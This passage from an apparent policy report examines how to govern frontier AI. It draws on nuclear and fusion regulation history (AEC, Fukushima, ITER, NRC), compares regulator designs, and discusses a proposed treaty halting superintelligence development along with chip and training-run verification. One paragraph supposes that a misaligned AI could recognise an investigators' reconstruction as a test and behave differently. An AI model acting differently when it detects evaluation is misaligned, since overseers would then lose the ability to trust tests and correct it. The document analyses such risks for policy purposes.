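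None of these arrangements requires a single owner. A government could require every AI company to have safety waivers approved by people who aren't responsible for product schedules, and could pay for a technical body that repeats the companies' tests. An international project could include both from the start, but only if its founders wrote them into the treaty. NASA's history suggests that adding them later is hard. NASA created its new safety office only after the Challenger accident, and 17 years later the Columbia investigators were still asking for an independent one.

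### How far a few famous accidents can be trusted

Seven famous accidents cannot show whether governments or companies are safer, because a fair comparison would also count the projects that went well. After a disaster, investigators search for ignored warnings and usually find some, but nobody similarly searches the files of projects where people ignored a warning and were lucky, or took it seriously and had no accident.

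Few of the cases closely resemble an international AI project. Only Ariane 5 and the collider were intergovernmental. ITER, the fusion reactor that 33 countries are building in France, has not started operating, so it has no operating record.

An AI project would begin with no safety record, and even an excellent record leaves much uncertainty about rare events. The Navy's 5,500 reactor-years without an accident can show only that accidents happen less than about once in 1,800 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors could therefore have an accident about every 18 years without contradicting the record. Similarly, 30,000 clean tests can show only that a model misbehaves less than about once in 10,000 tasks.

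People also survived these accidents and learned from them. CERN repaired its collider. The Soviet authorities made their other reactors less prone to power surges and made the emergency shutdown faster. Ariane's investigators identified the cause within seven weeks, and the rocket later flew successfully for many years. An accident that permanently removed human control would leave people unable to correct the mistake.

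### What the record suggests about misalignment

The record is most useful for judging the risk of misalignment caused by haste. In the earlier example, international ownership reduced that risk from 20 to 5 per cent and left the risk from ignorance at 10 per cent. Nothing in the history of NASA or the Soviet nuclear industry justifies assuming that reduction. If the project's members set a deadline as firm as the space station's, and the risk from haste fell only to 15 per cent, the total risk would be 23.5 per cent, higher than both the 14.5 per cent for the careful project and the 19 per cent for a good inspection regime.

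A government can use the same arithmetic to argue for ownership. CERN and the Navy's reactor programme show that public bodies can work carefully for decades, and a project built like them might well reach 5 per cent. So the rules on waivers, dissent and delay could matter as much as the number of countries that own the project.

These accidents reveal much less about misalignment from ignorance. The engineers were working with physics they largely understood, and they could explain the failures once they looked in the right place. When investigators reran Ariane's software with data from the real flight, it failed in the same way every time. So although people already knew of the danger in most of these accidents, it doesn't follow that most of the risk from AI also comes from neglecting known precautions.

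A misaligned AI system might not repeat its behaviour when investigators reconstruct an incident, because it could recognise the reconstruction as a test. None of these projects had to solve that problem, and even the best-run public project would need a way to deal with it.

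## Deciding who regulates a body that both builds and polices AI

When the US Navy's safety officials and programme managers disagreed, the government above them could settle the matter. An exclusive AI project founded by treaty would answer only to the governments that owned it. It would train frontier systems, decide whether they were safe enough to use, and help enforce the ban on anyone else training them.

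Building AI conflicts with policing it because member governments would judge the project's director mainly by results, such as new medicines or a lead over non-members. If the director held back a model for six months, people would notice the delay but not the accident it might have prevented.

The ban also leaves a regulator with no other developers to compare the project against. Suppose a regulator asks five companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. If four manage it, the regulator has good grounds to doubt the fifth when it says this is impossible. If an exclusive project's managers make the same claim, nobody else may legally train a model that could prove them wrong. The managers would also have a motive to call an outsider's safe design dangerous if it was better than theirs.

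### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic technology. In 1954, Congress let private companies build power reactors and told the commission to encourage the companies, protect the public from the reactors' hazards, and keep making weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that these jobs were incompatible within a single agency.

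Trouble began within two years, when a group of electricity companies applied in January 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor was an advanced type meant to produce more fuel than it used. The commission's panel of outside experts reported privately that too little was known to be sure it could run there without endangering the public.

The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted to show Congress that industry was making progress. In June he told a hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the commission had not yet decided whether to grant a permit. The commission refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only in confidence. On 2 August the commission granted the permit by three votes to one. A commissioner in the majority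 said that waiting for better assurance "might delay a very important program".

The permit was conditional, so the companies still had to answer the safety questions before they could run the reactor. But by then they would have spent so much money that it would be harder to refuse them. The reactor opened, and in October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked some of its coolant and part of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

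After the permit dispute, congressional staff considered dividing the commission but advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit good people. The consultants of 1946 had the same worry about recruiting inspectors. In 1957 Congress instead gave the expert panel permanent legal status, made its reports on licences public and required public hearings. The commission had opposed all three changes.

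Orders for reactors then grew much faster than the commission's ability to check the designs and plants. Between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do. The new reactors were also much larger. By 1967 experts could no longer assume that the building around a large reactor would contain the radiation if the core melted, so safety depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested properly.

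The commission had planned a test reactor for this purpose, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. In smaller tests in Idaho in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the same break that had drained the original coolant, and never reached the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the commission tried to keep the results from the public and even Congress, because they could slow licensing and endanger support for the breeder.

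The news came out anyway, and the commission then held 135 days of hearings, in which its own experts disagreed in public about whether its cooling rules were good enough. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the commission (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate development agency opened the following January.

No commercial reactor had caused a disaster by then. The case against the old commission was that it had concealed warnings and diverted money from safety research, and that the public no longer believed it. Safety was one motive for the change, but President Nixon had also asked, during the energy crisis of 1973 and 1974, for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing, presumably to speed it up.

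Separation did not make the new regulator competent. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the operators.

### Separation on paper

Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member state to ensure "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Members review one another's reports every few years, but the convention sets no penalty for a state that does not comply.

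Japan already belonged to the convention in 2001, when it created its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs during their careers. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami that reached site level could cut off all the plant's electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave it no specific order to do so.

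The parliamentary commission called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It blamed both the agency's position in the ministry and its lack of expertise, which forced officials to rely on what TEPCO told them. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with an authority outside the industry ministry and restricted its staff from returning to offices that promote nuclear power.

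The International Atomic Energy Agency also has a double mandate. Its statute requires it to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The conflict is milder than the American one was, because the IAEA does not own power stations or earn money from them, and separate departments do the two jobs. But it can still end up helping a country it suspects. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA's board suspended more than 20 technical aid projects there.

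One advantage of the double mandate is that many countries accept inspections partly because they get help with nuclear medicine, farming and power in return. An AI body that only issued prohibitions might attract few members. A body that also offered benefits could reduce the conflict of interest by giving the officials who distribute them no say over safety decisions.

### Why an international body is harder to regulate

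The Convention on Nuclear Safety sets rules for how states regulate nuclear power stations on their own territory. An international AI project would need equivalent rules in its founding treaty, because it might have no national regulator.

Like CERN, the fusion project ITER is largely immune from national courts. Its buildings and archives are also inviolable, which normally means officials may not enter or search them without consent. For an AI project, the same protection could cover the data centres and test records that a regulator most needs to see.

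Immunity can also leave victims without a remedy. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. When victims sued in New York, American courts dismissed the case because of the UN's immunity.

Governments still have a good reason to grant immunity. If the host country's police could seize an AI project's computers at will, the host would control the project even if the treaty made it jointly owned.

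The member governments are supposed to supervise the organisation, but they also own it. ITER's founding agreement, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), makes a council of its members responsible for the "promotion, overall direction and supervision" of its work. The council can waive ITER's immunity only by unanimous decision, so any member can block a waiver. The members are not liable for what ITER does. If it owed more compensation than its budget and insurance could cover, raising the budget would require their unanimous agreement.

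If an AI project with the same rules caused a large accident, the victims could be left waiting for every member to agree to pay. The members would have weaker financial reasons to prevent the accident than a company's shareholders, who can at least lose their investment.

### How France regulates ITER

ITER is nevertheless the best evidence that an outside regulator can control an international project. Its members are the European Atomic Energy Community, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Article 14 of their agreement requires the organisation to obey French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. Another article provides that the organisation's immunity does not weaken this duty. The council needs the European member's agreement to decide a safety question of this kind.

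The French regulator, then called ASN, approved ITER's design in 2012 and set several "hold points" that the project could not pass without permission. One applied to welding together the first two sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber where fusion will take place. Before making this weld, which the project regards as irreversible, ITER had to show that the building and its radiation shielding were safe.

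ITER applied for permission in February 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. On 25 January 2022 it wrote that it could not release the hold. Perrier (2022), in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, gives three reasons from the project's side, as ITER's head of safety and quality:

- ASN wanted more modelling to confirm that a concrete slab 120 metres long and 80 metres wide could support the finished machine under extreme conditions.
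- It wanted a fuller explanation of the maps that predict radiation levels wherever people will work.
- The edges of the two vessel sections did not match the design exactly, so ITER had to adjust its robotic welding, and ASN wanted more analysis of the new procedure.

ASN was blunter in its report for that year, describing a lack of safety culture in how ITER had handled some manufacturing faults, including the mismatched edges. It also asked for a new application based on the finalised design.

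At first the hold did not delay ITER, because the second section was still months from being ready to weld. ITER lowered the first section into place in May 2022, which the hold allowed. Late that year the project announced manufacturing defects in the vessel sections and corrosion in the panels that shield them from heat. ASN later reported that ITER had to lift the first section out again in 2023 for repairs. The repair would presumably have been much harder if ITER had already welded that section to its neighbour. The welding might not have started by then even without the hold, but the hold ensured that ITER could not rush into a step it was unable to undo.

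In April 2026 ASN's successor also exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from French and European pressure-equipment rules, according to Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026). Those rules came from ordinary reactors, where pressure is the main strain on the vessel, but in ITER magnetic forces are far larger. The regulator still oversees how ITER designs, builds and monitors the vessel. An AI regulator would constantly face requests for exemptions, and it would need enough expertise to tell whether a rule no longer made sense or was merely inconvenient.

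CERN has a looser arrangement with its hosts, France and Switzerland. Under a draft agreement with them that CERN (2010) sent to its council, CERN writes its own radiation and safety rules, and the two countries' authorities certify that these protect people as well as national law would. The authorities visit on dates agreed with CERN, though they can arrange extra visits, and either government can ask CERN to suspend operations to protect its country's security. This may be enough for a physics laboratory with little to hide, but it would be a poor way to detect an AI project running tests it had promised not to run.

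France had advantages in regulating ITER that an AI regulator might lack. It had decades of experience with its own large reactors, and no government feared losing a war or an industry if fusion arrived two years late. ASN could ask for calculations about concrete and radiation, whereas nobody has an alignment standard to apply to an AI model. But ITER's *Settlement of disputes* states that the organisation is exempt from lawsuits and enforcement proceedings in national courts. If ITER had defied the letter and started welding, it would have broken its treaty, but a French court might have been unable to stop it.

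### Designs for an AI regulator

The members of an AI project could put a regulator outside the project, in the host country, on the project's board, or above companies that build the AI under contract. The table shows how each option would probably work.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who has the expertise | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate international inspectorate | States, ideally including some that don't own the project | Those states, through fixed dues | Mostly the project, until the inspectorate trains its own staff | The inspectorate, but a host state has to enforce the order |
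| Host-state regulator | The host's government or parliament | The host's taxpayers, or the project through fees | The host, if it has a strong technical agency | The regulator, for data centres in its country |
| Independent board with a veto | Member governments or scientific academies | The project, from a protected budget | The board, which has full inside access | The board, at agreed checkpoints |
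| Contracted developers under a supervisor | Member governments | Member governments, which pay both | Mostly the contractors | The supervisor, by suspending a contract |

A separate inspectorate adds little if the same governments run it. Suppose nine states own the project and also fill the inspectorate's council. A majority that wants to continue training will probably win in both places. If the council had 21 seats and 12 belonged to states without a share in the project, the non-owners could order a stop by themselves. But the owners might never agree to this, since a hostile non-owner could vote for a stop just to hold them back. One compromise would let the inspectorate's technical staff order a short halt, with the council deciding only whether to extend it.

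The inspectorate would also have trouble finding experts, because an exclusive project would employ nearly everyone who had trained a frontier model. It could hire people from the project and, as Japan now does, restrict their return. A strict rule would discourage applicants, while a lax one would let inspectors do their work with a future job at the project in mind. The inspectorate would need its own computing power and copies of the models to run its own tests instead of relying on the project's results.

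The host-state design has worked for ITER, which is a single machine in one place, but it suits an AI project less well. An AI project might have data centres in nine countries, and if one country's regulator halted a training run, the staff could resume it in another within hours. The treaty would have to make a halt ordered by one host country's regulator binding in all of them.

This design also gives the host a great deal of power. Under Forethought's proposal, which gives the United States a majority of the votes, an American regulator that ordered a stop would often be defying its own government. Recent events at the NRC suggest what could happen to a regulator that did so.

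In June 2025, President Trump fired an NRC commissioner who had publicly defended the agency's independence. Camacho (2026) reports in *How the NRC lost its independence* that the White House now reviews the agency's draft rules, and that the president settles any disagreement between the two. Officials from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, help steer the rewriting of the rules. According to records reviewed by the news organisation ProPublica, one of these officials told colleagues to assume the NRC would do whatever they told it to. More than 400 people left the agency in about a year, while it hired about 60.

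The administration wants new reactors quickly, partly to power AI data centres, and its supporters argue that the NRC had become far too slow. Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* finds that the reforms are making the agency more efficient, but warns against undermining its independence. Nobody yet knows whether the changes will make reactors less safe, but they show that a government in a hurry can weaken a half-century-old separation without repealing the law behind it. Governments would probably feel more urgency about AI than they do about electricity. An AI treaty could offer some protection by giving regulators long fixed terms and preventing any single state from dismissing them.

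An independent board inside the project would see problems soonest. Hastings-Woodhouse would support such a board with a team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. This team would be separate from the people working to reduce that chance, because people who have spent a year on a safeguard are poor judges of whether it works. An internal audit team would check how the project managed its risks.

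Other proposals give experts less power. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory with two independent expert boards. One would check that the work matched the laboratory's mission, and the other would deal with larger models and their release. Both would advise, and the member countries would keep final control. The American commission's expert panel was in much the same position in 1956, when it warned clearly about the reactor near Detroit and the commissioners overruled it.

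Even a board with full legal power may be unable to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A board that vetoed a training run could meet the same resistance, although the OpenAI dispute was not about a particular run. The board of an exclusive project would be helped by the fact that staff had no rival frontier developer to join, but member governments could still replace the directors unless the treaty prevented it.

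Contracting out the work separates the builder from the supervisor more clearly, because the supervisor would train no models itself. If it hired two companies, it could compare them and let each test the other's models. With only one contractor, its threat to end the contract would be weak, because nobody else could finish the work.

The supervisor would still be a customer waiting for a product, as NASA was when its managers challenged Morton Thiokol's advice against launching Challenger. A share in the profits would worsen this conflict of interest. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the American agency that policed offshore drilling also collected the government's income from it, billions of dollars a year. The government broke up the agency after the accident. Under Forethought's proposal, the founding governments would share the project's profits, so an official who suspended a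 contractor would be cutting his employers' income.

No design in the table combines inside knowledge with full independence. A board with a veto and a separate inspectorate would make up for some of each other's weaknesses, because the board would learn of problems early and the inspectorate could go public if the members overruled it. Both would help more when misalignment comes from haste than when it comes from ignorance.

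### Inspectors of private companies

Leaving frontier AI with private companies avoids a single body that both builds and polices AI, but companies can capture their inspectors too. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because it did not have enough experts. An AI inspectorate would be under the same pressure, because governments can rarely match what frontier laboratories pay. Inspectors who hope to work for a laboratory later also have a reason not to offend it.

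The laboratories would pay for the standards body that Hassabis proposes. This arrangement is common and can work well if the law sets the fees and companies cannot withhold them. It becomes dangerous when a company can threaten to cut the budget or choose a more lenient examiner.

Competition between companies gives inspectors some help that a monopoly would not. If inspectors went easy on one laboratory, its competitors would know enough to notice and have a commercial reason to complain. But this protection fails when all the companies want the same thing, such as a weak rule that lets all of them train sooner.

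## Combining ownership, inspection and a verified halt

Ownership and inspection are ways to keep control while somebody builds frontier AI. Governments could also agree not to build superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They would need inspectors to enforce such a halt, and they might end it by starting a jointly owned project, so they could combine all three.

### An agreement to stop

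Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A shorter version appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbade anyone to develop superintelligence. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the treaty limits the computing used for training:

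- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** nobody may train a model, apart from approved exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** developers must submit their code and data beforehand and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree before training starts.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers need no permission.

MAGIC, the strictest ownership proposal, has the same upper limit but lets its own laboratory exceed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit was already below the frontier in 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

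The treaty would also ban research on more efficient training, more capable general-purpose systems, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease, and do safety research that did not make general-purpose systems more capable. An international office would settle borderline cases. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the banned research and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 such researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

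Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable answer to misalignment because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to align a superintelligence. Careful owners and strict inspectors can reduce *q*, the risk from haste, but the world faces *r*, the risk from ignorance, as soon as anyone builds a superintelligence. A halt postpones *r* while researchers try to lower it.

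The halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A halt that held would also end the race at the frontier and prevent misuse of more capable future models. It would do much less to prevent misuse of existing models such as Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI rates as Critical.

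### Checking chips and training runs

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to be housed at a registered site open to inspection. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly groups of different sizes could reach the treaty's upper limit, and how hard they would be to find.

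| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult |

The groups that could break the limit fastest are the easiest to find. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. To find smaller groups, governments would need sales records, informants and site visits. Sales records alone would miss smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

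Public information would not be enough either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used it to list more than 500 machines, but estimated that these were 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Governments could also look for unexplained spending on chips and data-centre parts, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as highly feasible within a year. New chips are easier to track because very few factories make the most advanced ones.

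Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into two checks, that each declared job happened as described and that no computing went undeclared. Suppose a company declares that a data centre spent March running an existing chatbot. Devices on the network cables could record data passing between the chips, and a small computer that both governments trusted could repeat part of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Power meters could show whether the chatbot accounted for all the electricity. If the company had secretly trained a model for a week, it would have to explain that week's computing.

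Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, network devices, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using these other three soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. Without much more engineering work, a determined state could probably get round the technical layers. Under the draft treaty, owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately monitor.

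If each layer had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret training run, the three human layers together would have an 87.5 per cent chance and all six would have a 98 per cent chance. The real figures would probably be lower, because a government that frightened its scientists into silence could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews.

Baker and colleagues caution that even perfect verification shows only that developers followed a rule, not that the rule makes AI safe. This is less of a problem for a halt than for other inspection regimes, because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody had trained a model above the limit. They would not need an alignment standard while the halt lasted.

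Verifying a halt might still require monitoring how people use existing models, which is harder than detecting training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That is harder to assume now that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Better methods and hidden chips

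Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three years to give the same protection. Some discoveries reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

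The treaty bans research into better methods for this reason, but that ban would be harder to verify than the limit on training. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed.

A government might also hide some of its chips. *Introducing Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips under its plan for slow joint development. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

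That estimate may be too reassuring for a complete halt. Under Plan A, a secret project has to catch up with monitored companies that keep improving, whereas under a halt everyone else has stopped. If methods became three times as efficient each year and a secret project obtained all of them, then within four years its 1.5 per cent of the world's chips could do as much as the entire stock could at the start. A long halt therefore depends heavily on the research ban.

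### Objections to a halt

Enforcement is the most serious practical objection. The draft treaty's governing council would at first consist of the United States and China, and both would have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Baruch opposed this kind of veto in 1946. The treaty partly makes up for it by relying on each country's own intelligence agencies. Other states could also treat a refusal as a sign of cheating, as Baker and colleagues note they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

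If sanctions failed, members could sabotage a violator's data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. That threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to act, and that an explicit threat makes violations less likely. This reply depends on governments sharing that view of the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and Trump and Xi both rejected a slowdown in September 2026.

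A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Existing models and the exceptions for medicine would preserve some of these, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose others. *Introducing Plan A* adds that while people wait, they remain exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on *r*. If these other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, and better AI would remove it, a 20-year halt adds about 2 percentage points of risk. This would cancel the entire gain for someone who thinks *r* is 2 per cent, but it would be much smaller than the 40-point gain for someone who expects the research to cut *r* from 50 per cent to 10.

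Nobody knows when it would be safe to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have succeeded for years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. But researchers could build that record only on weaker systems, and their methods might fail on a much more capable one. Governments would therefore need something close to an alignment standard to end the halt, though they could run it without one.

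Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment is a reason to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could later shorten. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. *Introducing Plan A* warns that a deal with no plan for using the time would probably collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years in practice.

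### Belfield's four institutions

A government that rejects a complete halt can still combine inspection with ownership. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would reinforce one another:

- **National regulation.** Developers would assess the risks before a large training run, protect their model weights, report how they used their data centres and accept independent tests.
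- **An international AI agency.** It would harmonise these national rules, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI.
- **A secure chips agreement.** Members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that followed the agency's rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA safeguards.
- **An allied partnership.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly pay for the largest training runs. If a pilot project went well, the partnership could absorb the remaining frontier projects.

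Access to chips would give countries a reason to join. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country that lost its supply would soon fall behind. Belfield also points out that many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This advantage would shrink as China built its own supply chain.

The package would help most against misuse by outsiders, because they would have trouble buying chips or stealing weights. It could also end the race among allied companies if the partnership absorbed them all. Risk assessments before training would catch some misalignment caused by haste, but the package has no specific remedy for misalignment caused by ignorance.

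The race with China would continue for some time. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, and expects China to stay out of the agency too. The partnership would seek agreements with adversaries only in the final phase. By then China might have spent years trying to catch up with a project designed to stay ahead of it.

The partnership would also fall short of joint control. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions, while allies would be consulted and could leave if they disagreed. The international agency could inspect the partnership, so the developer would not be inspecting itself, but this separation would mean little if the United States dominated both organizations.

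Belfield concedes that the case for the package would be much weaker if developers no longer needed huge data centres. The package also depends on American politics. Belfield counted a presidential order on AI among the first steps, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Owning only the safety research

Governments could jointly own a laboratory that studied alignment and trained no frontier models. Even rivals have reason to share such research, because a misaligned system could harm them all. Governments could start the laboratory without merging any companies or waiting for a treaty.

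The laboratory's research would aim to lower *r*, but it would not directly reduce racing or misuse. If it halved *r* in the earlier example and every developer used its methods, the total risk in a race would fall from 28 to 24 per cent. Inspectors could require developers to use those methods.

The laboratory would need access to the companies' most capable models to test its methods. Its members would also have to decide which results to publish, because safety research that makes AI more useful could speed up the race. Training on human ratings, for example, grew partly out of safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful.

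During a halt, such a laboratory could keep studying the most capable existing models. It could also advise governments on whether to lift the restrictions and, unlike the companies, it would have no products waiting for release. Its staff might still be biased, because ending the halt could either increase their budgets or eliminate their jobs.

### Inspection first, a merger later

Governments could also begin with measures that require little trust and decide later whether to merge the frontier projects. Scher and colleagues outline a similar path to their halt, starting with declarations and shared information and ending with a treaty. A path that left room for a merger could have four steps:

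1. Governments report serious incidents, give notice of the largest training runs and start registering chips.
2. Inspectors check the register, watch large training runs and test the technical methods of verification.
3. Governments agree on a limit that no developer may pass, with training stopped by default when a developer reaches it.
4. If they later decide that going further is safe enough, only a joint project may do so.

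The United States and China have begun the first step by agreeing on a channel for AI incidents, but they have not agreed to give notice of training runs or to declare their chips.

Before any merger, inspections would slow the race and reduce misalignment caused by haste. The limit would hold back misalignment caused by ignorance for as long as governments enforced the limit. Chip tracking would make misuse by outsiders harder, but a merger at the end would bring back the danger of the project's own members misusing its systems.

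This order would let governments see whether their partners kept small promises before trusting them with model weights. Meanwhile, separate companies could keep finding faults in one another's models. An exclusive project would also need the chip register to enforce its ban on rivals. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their halt, so a halt could lead to joint ownership.

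The main danger is that the merger never happens. Each year, companies would have more to lose by joining, and the leading country might see no reason to share a growing advantage. If the limit in the third step held, governments would have time to arrange the merger. Without that limit, they might still be inspecting separate companies when one of them trained a superintelligence.

Governments can therefore delay the decision to merge more safely than they can delay the chip register. Each year without the register adds unrecorded chips, while better methods reduce the number of chips a secret project needs.
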